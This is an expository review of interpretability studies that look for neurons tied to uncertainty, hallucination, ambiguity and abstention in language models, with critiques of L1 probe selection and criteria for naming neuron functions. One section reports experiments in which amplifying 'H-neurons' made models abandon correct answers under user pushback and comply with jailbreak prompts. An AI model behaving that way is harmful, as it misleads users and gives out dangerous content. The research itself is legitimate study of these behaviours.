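Moving a weight from zero by a small amount ε adds λε to the penalty and reduces the prediction error by about gε, where *g* is the slope of the error at zero. If *g* is smaller than λ, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the weight stays at exactly zero, as most weights do. A squared penalty adds only about λε², which is negligible when ε is small, so almost any neuron with some predictive value keeps a small weight.

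As a simplified example, suppose three neurons are independent and their best weights without a penalty are 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each weight, stopping at zero, which leaves 1.5, 0 and 0. A squared penalty of similar strength shrinks all three by a third, to about 1.33, 0.27 and 0.07.

The number of neurons with nonzero weights depends on λ, so a finding that only a few neurons predict the label is partly a result of the λ the researchers chose. A weight of zero also doesn't show that a neuron lacks information about the label. If two neurons' activations always rise and fall together, the probe can give one of them zero weight without losing accuracy.

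### Semantic entropy neurons

Han, Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, applied this method to uncertainty in 2024. Their label was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording. To compute it, researchers sample several answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing and take the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

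Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. If half the probability is on "10 cents" and half on "$0.10", the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. If half is on "10 cents" and half on "5 cents", they form two groups and the semantic entropy is one bit.

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimated semantic entropy with linear probes on a model's hidden states (the residual stream at a particular layer). Han and colleagues added an L1 penalty and found that probes reading a very small set of units predicted semantic entropy as well as probes reading all of them. They also report that intervening on these units changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers.

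This study uses semantic entropy as both the label and the measured behaviour, so the name fits the evidence unusually well. The claim is also fairly modest, because semantic entropy, like token entropy, doesn't identify the source of the uncertainty. A unit that predicts and changes it need not be related to any one source. The effect may also be quite general, since anything that flattens the next-token probabilities, such as a higher temperature, tends to make sampled answers differ more in meaning.

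The "hidden-state neurons" that Han and colleagues study are entries in the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Many components add to each entry, so changing an entry doesn't identify which component produced the signal.

### H-neurons

The best-known claim about hallucination concerns MLP neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.3 70B, for neurons whose activity predicts false answers.

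They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times, which gives a clean contrast between stable knowledge and stable error. They left out questions where the model said it didn't know, so the probe's data contained no refusals.

Instead of the raw activation, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

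c_j = ‖z_j u_j‖ / ‖Σ_k z_k u_k‖

where z_j is the neuron's activation and u_j its output weights. They averaged this share over the tokens that contained the answer itself, and separately over the other tokens in the response. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as "yes". Correct answers and the surrounding words counted as "no", which discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence.

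The measure uses lengths, so it ignores whether the neuron pushes forwards or backwards along its output direction. It can also rise when the rest of the layer's output shrinks, even if the neuron's own activation stays the same.

Gao and colleagues trained an L1 probe on these shares and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, well below the 0.1% upper limit given in the paper's summary. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each have about 459,000 MLP neurons, of which roughly 160 are H-neurons in Mistral and about nine in Llama.

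The researchers chose the value of λ that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at TriviaQA, so a small drop in TriviaQA performance is not an independent finding.

On single, newly sampled answers to TriviaQA questions, probes on H-neurons were 70.1–83.6% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 56.1–68.4% for probes on the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron probes were also more accurate in every model on biomedical questions (66.0–75.5% against 52.8–66.9%), although they were trained only on general-knowledge questions. This is good evidence that the neurons track something broader than the wording of TriviaQA.

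The results were less consistent on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Accuracy reached 96.7% in Llama 3.3 70B, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, so the false answers in that model must have been easy to tell apart.

Gao and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining them, to the base version of each model, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The probes still predicted false answers better than chance. Instruction training had also changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of most other neurons. The researchers conclude that H-neurons originate in pre-training. The probe result shows that the predictive signal is present before instruction training, but they ran their scaling experiments on the instruction-tuned models, so it is less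 clear whether the neurons have the same effect on behaviour in the base models.

In those experiments, they multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3, where 1 leaves the model unchanged. They used four tests:

- whether the model accepts a question's false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers
- whether it adopts invented information from a passage in the prompt
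- whether it abandons a correct answer after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- whether it gives harmful information in response to a jailbreak, a prompt that developers' safety training should have taught it to refuse

Higher factors generally led to more compliance on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones, or about nine and seven percentage points over the full range from 0 to 3. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell, and the researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes the model into states it doesn't normally reach.

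The label here was a false answer to a factual question, but the behaviour was over-compliance, which Gao and colleagues define as satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. They treat this difference as a discovery. They predicted that if a model invents an answer because it tends to give people what they ask for, then neurons that predict invented answers should also affect flattery and responses to harmful requests. The results mostly agreed with this prediction.

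The evidence for the compliance reading comes entirely from the scaling experiments. In the training data, the model always complied by giving an answer, and the examples differed only in whether the answer was true. The passage test is also a doubtful measure of over-compliance, because a model that answers from the passage is following the prompt's instructions. The random neurons were a control only for detection. The scaling experiments compared the model only with itself at other scaling factors, so they can't show whether amplifying a different set of equally active neurons would have made it just as compliant.

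Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying H-neurons is not enough for effective control, and that the difficulty is to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful. They did not directly measure whether different datasets lead to the same neurons. A later audit, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), addresses this question.

### Ambiguity-encoding neurons

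In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report that even fewer units, one to three, are enough to tell an ambiguous question from a clear one. They call these units ambiguity-encoding neurons. Like Han and colleagues' units, these neurons are entries in the hidden state, here at layer 14.

The researchers used two datasets of paired questions, with one ambiguous and one clear question in each pair. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is paired with the clearer "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the hidden state over all the tokens in each question, then trained a logistic regression probe on the averages from 400 questions of each kind. They ranked the entries of the averaged hidden state by the size of their weights in the probe. They then added random noise to the top few entries, varying how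 many, and kept the number that reduced the probe's accuracy most. Finally, they trained a new probe on those entries alone and tested it on 1,000 questions of each kind.

To test for a causal effect, they took 100 ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer and 100 clear ones, and computed the main direction along which the hidden states varied between the groups. They added this direction to the hidden state, but only in the chosen entries, on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had previously answered outright. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model now abstained. The results for one of the datasets, AmbigQA, were as follows:

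| Model | Entries chosen | Accuracy of a probe on those entries | Abstention after steering those entries | Abstention after steering all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% | 13.2% | 53.6% |

The small probes scored within about three points of probes that read the whole hidden state. The same entries ranked highest on the second dataset, SituatedQA, where the small probes reached 92.4–96.9%. Steering also worked in reverse. When the researchers subtracted the direction on questions the model had declined, the model answered 16.6–56.2% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

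These prediction scores are the highest of any study in this group, but question length could also explain them. The clear question in each pair is usually the ambiguous one with added detail, so it is longer. In many language models, a few entries of the hidden state take very large values at the first token, whatever the text. Averaging such an entry over the tokens turns it into a measure of length. If it is 300 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere, its average is about 30 over ten tokens and 20 over fifteen.

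Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with several prompting methods and one entropy-based method, none of which exceeded 62.1%. A classifier given only the question's length would have been a more useful comparison. In Gemma 7B, the single entry predicted ambiguity with over 90% accuracy by layer 2, which is early for a model to have detected that a question has two possible meanings. This result resembles those from the early probes of Ghosh and colleagues, most of which did no better than a classifier trained on the question's words.

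The steering result needs a separate explanation, since there is no obvious reason for a measure of length to affect abstention. The size of the push may partly explain it. Steering changes the entries that vary most between the two groups by the largest amounts, so a single highly variable entry can receive much of the total push. Zhang and colleagues compared their entries with the top 50, the top 100 and the whole hidden state, all of which include the chosen entries. Pushing some other entry by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

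The label in this study was ambiguity, but the behaviour it measured was abstention of any kind. After steering, Gemma responded to "Who is the current prime minister of iraq?" by explaining that it had no access to real-time information. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count such replies as abstentions, even though they express missing knowledge rather than doubt about what the user meant.

The researchers checked for false alarms by running the small probes on TriviaQA, and the probes correctly classified 88.7–98.5% of its questions as clear. They didn't run this check on the steering, which might make the model decline clear questions too, so the study doesn't establish whether ambiguity has its own mechanism. Zhang and colleagues do claim that the entries causally control the shift from answering to abstaining, but only for the three models and two datasets they tested.

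### Role-sensitive neurons

In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) focused on abstention. They added a fifth option, "I am not sure", to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and told the model it was either an expert or a non-expert in the subject. Llama 3 8B chose the new option 44.8% of the time as a non-expert and 6.9% as an expert. Its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, at 69.3% as a non-expert and 67.2% as an expert.

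They argue from this that the role changes a model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge. The evidence is weaker in Mistral 7B, where abstention fell from 72.7% to 24.7% but accuracy on answered questions also fell, from 76.5% to 64.9%, so the additional answers were evidently less reliable.

To find the units responsible, the researchers did not train a probe. They took the questions on which the two roles led to different choices and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

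Δμ = (1/N) Σ_i [ h_expert(x_i) − h_non-expert(x_i) ]

They then kept the 0.5% of entries with the largest average difference, or about 20 of the 4,096 in each layer of Llama 3 8B. In most experiments they used only layers 11 to 19, so the intervention covered about 180 entries. They call these role-sensitive neurons, though these too are entries in the residual stream. They used no probe, so there is no prediction score, and the only evidence that these entries track the role is that their average differs between the two prompts.

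The causal effect was large. Adding four times the average difference to these entries reduced the non-expert's abstention from 44.77% to 3.73% and raised its overall accuracy from 38.65% to 63.22%, almost exactly the expert's score. Subtracting three times the difference raised abstention to 65.13%. The same intervention on random entries left abstention nearly unchanged, at 43.36%. When the difference was added, abstention fell by 41 points and overall accuracy rose by 25, so about 60% of the additional answers were correct. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so this result supports the view that the non-expert prompt had led the model to abstain on questions it could have answered.

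The researchers used MMLU questions both to select the entries and to test them, but the effect transferred to ARC, a set of science questions. The non-expert's abstention on ARC fell from 43.90% to 0.46% without selecting new entries.

Huang and colleagues call this "gain control", by analogy with a volume knob. Setting the entries to zero lowered the non-expert's abstention from 44.77% to 23.25%, which the researchers take to mean that the entries had been suppressing answers. But it also lowered the expert's abstention, from 6.87% to 4.02%. This doesn't fit the analogy well, because if the expert prompt turns the same knob the other way, removing the entries' contribution should make the expert abstain more. Zero may not be a neutral setting for these entries, in which case the result is weak evidence of what they normally contribute.

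Which entries are chosen may also matter less than the name suggests. When the researchers used a t-test to choose entries by how consistently they differed between the roles, abstention fell to 5.06%. Either the two methods select many of the same entries or several different sets can produce the effect.

The label in this study was the role in the prompt, and the behaviour was abstention. The two overlap because the researchers selected questions on which the roles led to different choices, often with "I am not sure" as one of them. The average difference between roles therefore already includes much of the difference between answering and abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues' steering vector had a similar problem.

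The researchers also tested whether steering affected other signs of confidence. In an academic test without role prompts, the model rated its willingness to reason at about 4.9 on average on a scale from 0 to 9, and steering raised this to about 7.6. They then counted confident phrases such as "the answer is" and hedges such as "maybe" in solutions to 300 arithmetic word problems. Positive steering raised the ratio of confident phrases to hedges and self-corrections in both models. In Llama 3 8B, however, hedges also increased, from 13 to 22, and the ratio rose only because confident phrases became much more common.

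Huang and colleagues distinguish this confidence from knowledge. Positive steering lowered Llama 3 8B's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 51.0% to 46.0%. In Mistral 7B, it sharply reduced the entropy of the model's predictions without improving accuracy, which the researchers call "unwarranted certainty". They claim that these entries regulate whether a model commits to an answer, but they have tested this only in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

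### When a unit earns a working name

The argument for naming units on this kind of evidence is that prediction and intervention each make up for a weakness in the other. A unit that only predicts a behaviour may have no influence on it, and a unit that affects the behaviour only when researchers alter its activity may normally play no part in it. But if a unit's activity predicts a behaviour on new questions, and changing the unit affects how often the behaviour occurs more than an equal change to other units does, it would be unreasonable to treat the connection as a coincidence.

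Researchers can reasonably call a neuron whose activity tracks uncertainty an "uncertainty neuron", even if nobody has traced the circuit around it. This working name claims less than "dedicated" does, because it allows the neuron to have other functions and other neurons to do the same job. Researchers can replace the name when they learn more. In the meantime it is useful, because a developer can monitor the neuron for signs of uncertainty and adjust its activity.

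This argument works best when the predicted label and the changed behaviour are the same, as they are for semantic entropy neurons. Each of the other three studies could match the two with one more measurement, taken without steering. Zhang and colleagues could test whether their entries predict which ambiguous questions a model declines, and Huang and colleagues could do the same for "I am not sure" within a single role. For H-neurons, the test would be whether their normal activity predicts which false premises a model accepts.

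## The case against single neurons: correlated units and distributed signals

A working name such as "H-neuron" implies that the search found particular neurons rather than a few members of a much larger group. Sceptics accept that a small set of neurons can predict false answers and that amplifying the set can change a model's behaviour, but they argue that neither result shows that the function is located in those neurons. If later components respond to the direction in which a neuron pushes the residual stream, amplifying that neuron will have an effect even when the model normally uses other neurons to push in that direction.

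### How an L1 probe chooses between near-copies

The first reason for doubt is that the L1 penalty is unreliable when neurons are correlated. Suppose the activities of neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95. In one sample of questions, A has a correlation of 0.60 with the label "false answer" and B has 0.57. A simple probe minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, with λ = 0.2 and every variable scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

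With A alone, the best weight is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. B's weight leaves zero only if the slope of the error there is greater than λ, and the slope is

g = 0.57 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.19

This is just below 0.2, so B gets a weight of exactly zero. B predicts the label almost as well as A, but A already accounts for nearly everything that B could add.

In a second sample, the two correlations could be swapped by chance. B would then get a weight of 0.40 and A would get zero. The two probes would be equally accurate but have no neuron in common. In the first sample, a squared penalty (0.25 times the sum of the squared weights) would have kept both neurons, with weights of about 0.27 and 0.21.

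A and B have correlated activations and are interchangeable for prediction, but they may affect the model differently. Their effects depend on their output weights, which may point in unrelated directions. One could drive the behaviour while the other has no influence on it, and the probe's accuracy would not show which one drives it.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes probes with an elastic-net penalty, which combines the absolute and squared penalties so that correlated neurons can keep their weights as a group. With this method, some grammatical categories, such as verbs, involved many neurons, and others, such as interjections, involved fewer.

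### Testing whether H-neurons are unique

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined how much the problem affects H-neurons. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using questions from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions from web users. They then ran four tests of the choice of neurons and one of their causal effect.

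Unlike in the original search, they fixed the penalty strength in advance and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including those more active for correct answers. They also counted refusals as wrong answers instead of excluding them as Gao and colleagues had. Detection still worked in Gemma, where nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ and four gave 0.628 on NQ-Open.

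In the first test, the researchers looked for near-copies of each H-neuron in Gemma by finding the most closely correlated neuron that the probe had not selected. The correlation exceeded 0.7 for 19 of the 22 H-neurons. These were 7 of the 10 selected in a second run on TriviaQA and all 12 selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open. The highest correlation was 0.973.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons are strongly correlated with others, but a correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half their variance, so many of the correlated neurons are not near-copies. The measure itself may also produce some of the correlation, since the shares of all the neurons in a layer rise together when the layer's total output shrinks. Without the same figure for randomly chosen neurons, the test can't show whether H-neurons have more strong correlations than other neurons do.

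The second test measured how much the selection changes with the data. The researchers drew five bootstrap samples (samples of the same size as the original, drawn with replacement), ran the search on each and compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets of neurons is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. It averaged 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, so on TriviaQA a little over six in ten neurons typically reappeared.

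All three averages are below 0.7, the level Cavus and colleagues suggest for a stable selection, though they describe their thresholds as guidelines rather than principled limits. The threshold is demanding for small sets, since two sets of ten would have to share nine neurons to pass. Two random sets of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so the search finds something reproducible, although it doesn't reliably return the same list.

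In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found a similar figure in five other models. They retrained each of their L1 probes with five random seeds, and the average Jaccard similarity over 60 experiments was 0.467.

In the third test, Cavus and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons. The two lists shared only one of ten neurons on TriviaQA, two of eight on BioASQ and none of four on NQ-Open. The squared penalty divides weight among correlated neurons, so a neuron with five near-copies can rank below a less informative neuron that has none. We would therefore expect this disagreement if the L1 probe had picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons. It doesn't show that the L2 ranking is better at finding the neurons that matter.

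Another test compared the neurons selected on each dataset. TriviaQA shared four H-neurons with BioASQ and one with NQ-Open, while BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. The four-neuron overlap is far larger than expected by chance. One of those four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating it alone, but they did not run that experiment.

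The lack of a common neuron is weaker evidence than the probe results, because the NQ-Open set contained only four neurons and the selection varies even within one dataset. A probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the search on BioASQ selected none of the same neurons. Two non-overlapping sets of neurons can therefore carry much of the same information about false answers.

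### The comparison with random neurons

In the remaining test, which was causal, Cavus and colleagues set the H-neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly. For comparison, they also intervened on random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | No intervention | H-neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
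|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Suppressing H-neurons reportedly has a statistically significant effect beyond the effect of suppressing random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing H-neurons reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while suppressing random neurons reduced it by 1.4, so at most one point of the reduction is specific to H-neurons.

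The reported significance test doesn't address that one point. It is McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on the same questions and uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If *b* answers went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Cavus and colleagues applied it to suppression and no intervention, and obtained p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma. This shows that suppressing the H-neurons changed accuracy. To show that it did so more than suppressing random neurons, they would have needed to compare those two conditions with each other.

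Such a comparison might or might not have been significant. The experiment used 500 questions and five random seeds, so pooling everything gives 2,500 answers, and a one-point difference is 25 of them. By McNemar's formula, that difference would be significant only if the two conditions gave different outcomes on fewer than about 163 answers. Even that threshold would be too lenient, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent and the result would apply only to one choice of random neurons, not to random neurons in general.

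In the MedGemma experiment, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing H-neurons lowered it by 0.9 points. Neither H-neuron effect stands out against a change that large from random neurons. H-neurons may still have a small specific effect, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

The direction of the effects is also hard to interpret. If H-neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell in both models, and doubling the neurons' activations also lowered it. One would expect both results if any disturbance to these neurons made the model slightly worse.

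The accuracy test provides little evidence about compliance. Gao and colleagues linked H-neurons to over-compliance and did not claim that suppressing them makes answers more accurate. A less compliant model might decline more questions, and a judge that counts refusals as errors would record this as a loss of accuracy. The two studies also selected the neurons for their interventions differently. However, the compliance experiments had no random-neuron control of their own, so neither study shows whether the effect on compliance is specific to H-neurons.

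### When random neurons predict as well

If information about false answers is widely distributed, a large enough random set of neurons should also predict them. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested this on medical questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on neurons in a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, and varied how many neurons each probe could use.

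In BioMistral 7B, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe and 0.769 for one on the whole layer. The other three models showed the same pattern. Neurons chosen for their individual predictive power clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage disappeared by about 300 neurons.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Measure a neuron's signal by *d*, the difference between its average activity on false and correct answers divided by its standard deviation. If *k* neurons have the same *d* and independent noise, the best weighted sum of their activities has a signal of

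d_total = d√k

A neuron with *d* = 0.1 is almost useless alone, with an AUROC of about 0.53, but a hundred of them with independent noise together reach a *d* of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Four independent neurons with *d* = 0.5 carry the same amount of signal in a more compact form. Real neurons share some of their noise, so adding more eventually stops helping.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a more careful version of this comparison, with 250 random sets at each set size from 4 to 256 neurons, all matched to the selected neurons layer by layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in every model. Outside TriviaQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and Qwen showed none at any size. The paper describes the selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a signal that other neurons also carry.

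In the original H-neuron study, Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with equally small random sets of neurons, and selection helps most when sets are small. Their finding that H-neurons predict better is therefore compatible with the sceptics' view that other neurons also carry the information.

Similar patterns appear outside hallucination research. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) describes probes for language skills built on successive groups of Llama 2 7B neurons, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Accuracy fell only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked group beat the random baseline.

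These results all concern prediction, and a signal that many neurons carry could still have its effect through only a few of them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence about redundancy. The study groups neurons into "communities" that jointly support a behaviour, then removes members and measures the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. In one community of six neurons, removing the neuron with the strongest individual effect barely changed the prediction. Removing a second neuron as well gave a divergence of 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. But in a community that copies text from the context, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy is common enough to be a serious worry, but researchers can't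 assume it for every behaviour.

### Probe accuracy and the quality of a ranking

Another objection applies to any study that uses the same probe to choose neurons and to evaluate that choice. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this practice on two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. They treated each of the 768 entries in a word's vector representation as a neuron and used grammatical properties such as tense and gender as labels. They ranked the neurons in three ways and tested each ranking with two kinds of probe, at least one of which had not been used to produce that ranking.

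In more than half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer tested in M-BERT, one kind of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking of neurons than the other kind did with its own ranking. High accuracy can therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons. One of the two probes also tended to memorise which words went with which labels.

They then changed the chosen entries and checked which word the model predicted. A successful change would alter the tense but keep the verb, for example by turning "makes" into "made". The simplest ranking usually did best in this test, although it had usually trailed the others in the probing tests. It used no probe and ordered entries by the difference between their averages for each label. So the entries from which a probe can best read a property are not necessarily those the model uses most.

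This partly supports Huang and colleagues' method of choosing role-sensitive neurons by a difference in averages. It is also a reason not to treat Zhang and colleagues' high probe accuracy as evidence that they chose the right entries, because they selected the entries with one logistic probe and evaluated them with another.

### Neurons or learned features

Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claims. They accept that H-neurons predict false answers and reject only the idea that the signal is located solely in these neurons. They interpret the neurons found in one run of the search as a few representatives of a larger, correlated structure. "H-neurons" could still be a useful name for that structure, or for one detector of it.

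Many sceptics go further and argue that neurons are the wrong unit to study. If a model stores concepts as directions across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, researchers should study learned features instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view by comparing how many MLP neurons and how many sparse autoencoder features it takes to account for a behaviour.

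Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They measured the difference *m* between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. For a chosen set of units *C*, they mean-ablated everything outside it and computed

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with all the units ablated. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with only the chosen units intact, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, ablating the chosen units and keeping the rest, in which case the same ratio should be close to zero.

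About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, roughly the same as the number of learned features needed. The second measure tests directly for redundancy. If other neurons could also have produced the behaviour, it would have survived when the researchers ablated the chosen ones.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons using gradients rather than a probe. They estimated how much each neuron's activation contributed to the output, so two neurons with correlated activity but different effects get different scores. In a second task, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they scaled one neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the 50 questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

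The result weakens the general argument against neurons, but it supports the existence of uncertainty neurons only indirectly. Neither task involved uncertainty, and the result concerns 200 neurons rather than one. The study also does not show that the neurons are specific to the task. A neuron can be necessary for subject-verb agreement and also contribute to many other behaviours, as superposition predicts.

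The finding also applies only to neurons in the strict sense. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons, they needed about a hundred times as many units. They suggest this is because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output entries lack. The "neurons" of Han, Zhang and Huang and their respective colleagues are entries in the residual stream, so this result gives them little support.

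Learned features only approximate the model's activations and can leave out something important. Replacing neurons with features also wouldn't solve the selection problem, because an L1 probe's selection between two correlated features would be just as arbitrary.

### Which neurons the criticism reaches

This objection applies most strongly to H-neurons, because an L1 probe determined both which neurons were selected and how many. It also applies to semantic entropy neurons, since Han and colleagues also used an L1 penalty. It applies somewhat less to Zhang and colleagues' ambiguity entries, because the same entries ranked highest on two datasets, although the ranking would also be stable if the probe had consistently detected question length. For role-sensitive neurons, the concern is that different ways of choosing entries had similar effects.

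Entropy neurons largely avoid the problem of correlated units. Stolfo and colleagues identified them from the model's fixed weights alone, without questions or labels, so resampling the data can't change the list. Two entropy neurons that are always active together still get separate scores, and neither keeps the other off the list. The same weights can also be used to predict how a neuron will affect the output, which can't be done from its correlation with a label.

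This protection covers only the neurons' effect on the output. Researchers still have to decide how many neurons to include. Several entropy neurons can write to the same null space, so ablating one may underestimate the group's effect. Claims about when the neurons are active, such as neuron 11.2378's response to repeated text, depend on the inputs tested, as with any other neuron.

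## What a neuron must show before it is named for a function

An active neuron always adds something to the residual stream, so it has effects, usually several. Calling it a "confidence neuron" treats one of those effects as its function. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, neurons often don't correspond neatly to functional roles, so a sound experiment can still lead to a misleading name.

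### Effects and functions

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are effects, but only pumping is its function, even though doctors find the sound useful. Philosophers explain the difference in two main ways, which set different standards for naming a neuron for a function.

Cummins proposed the causal-role account of function in *Functional Analysis* (1975). As Craver summarizes it in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, a part's role function is a capacity of the part that helps explain a capacity of the system containing it. Pumping is the heart's function because it helps explain how the body circulates blood.

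On this account, a part's function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain, which can make functions too easy to find. Cummins observes that for any effect a part has, some condition of the system will depend on it. The heart's activity, for example, also keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. As a safeguard, he says that an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it (quoted in Millikan 2021, *Biofunctions*).

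The explanation of entropy neurons does well by this standard. The neurons lengthen a vector and a normalisation step divides by its length, which changes the model's confidence, but neither operation is itself a kind of confidence. The explanation "The model hallucinates because its hallucination neurons are active" does badly because it attributes to the neurons the capacity it is meant to explain.

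Cummins also distinguishes what something can do from what it functions as. An object may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Steering experiments often establish only a capability. They do show causation in the interventionist sense described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. But if a neuron's activation changes in that way only when an experimenter intervenes, the resulting effect isn't part of how the model normally works.

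The operating conditions matter too. Millikan's example is a washing machine, which can clean clothes, rattle the dishes in the cupboard or warm the room. Its makers designed it to clean clothes, on a level floor and at about 110 volts. For a neuron, the equivalent conditions are the kinds of text and the range of activations the claim covers.

### Eight criteria

If a neuron is named for what it detects, it should be more active in that condition than in others, on examples that researchers did not use to find it. Otherwise, they can select a neuron whose correlation with the label is due to chance. With 200 examples, the correlation between an unrelated neuron and a label is typically within about 0.07 of zero. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons. If they were all independent and unrelated to the label, the highest correlation would still be around 0.3, and it would fall back towards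 zero on new examples.

Ablating the neuron should change the behaviour while its activation stays within the natural range, so that damage to the model isn't mistaken for the neuron's function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether researchers can intervene without pushing a model outside the conditions of its training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) provide an extreme case in *Context Copying Modulation*. They ablated about ten entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B and counted how many answers then came from a different source of knowledge. Setting each neuron to its average switched the source for 0.5% of answers, while setting each to three standard deviations above its average, or to its maximum if that was lower, switched it for 99.5%. Each neuron can reach that value on its own, but all ten may never be that high at once in normal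 use.

Raising the neuron's activation should also have an effect, ideally the opposite of ablation. Ablation alone can't distinguish a neuron that controls a behaviour from one that supplies something the behaviour needs. The audit of H-neurons shows why the direction of the effect matters, because accuracy fell both when the researchers suppressed the neurons and when they doubled their activation.

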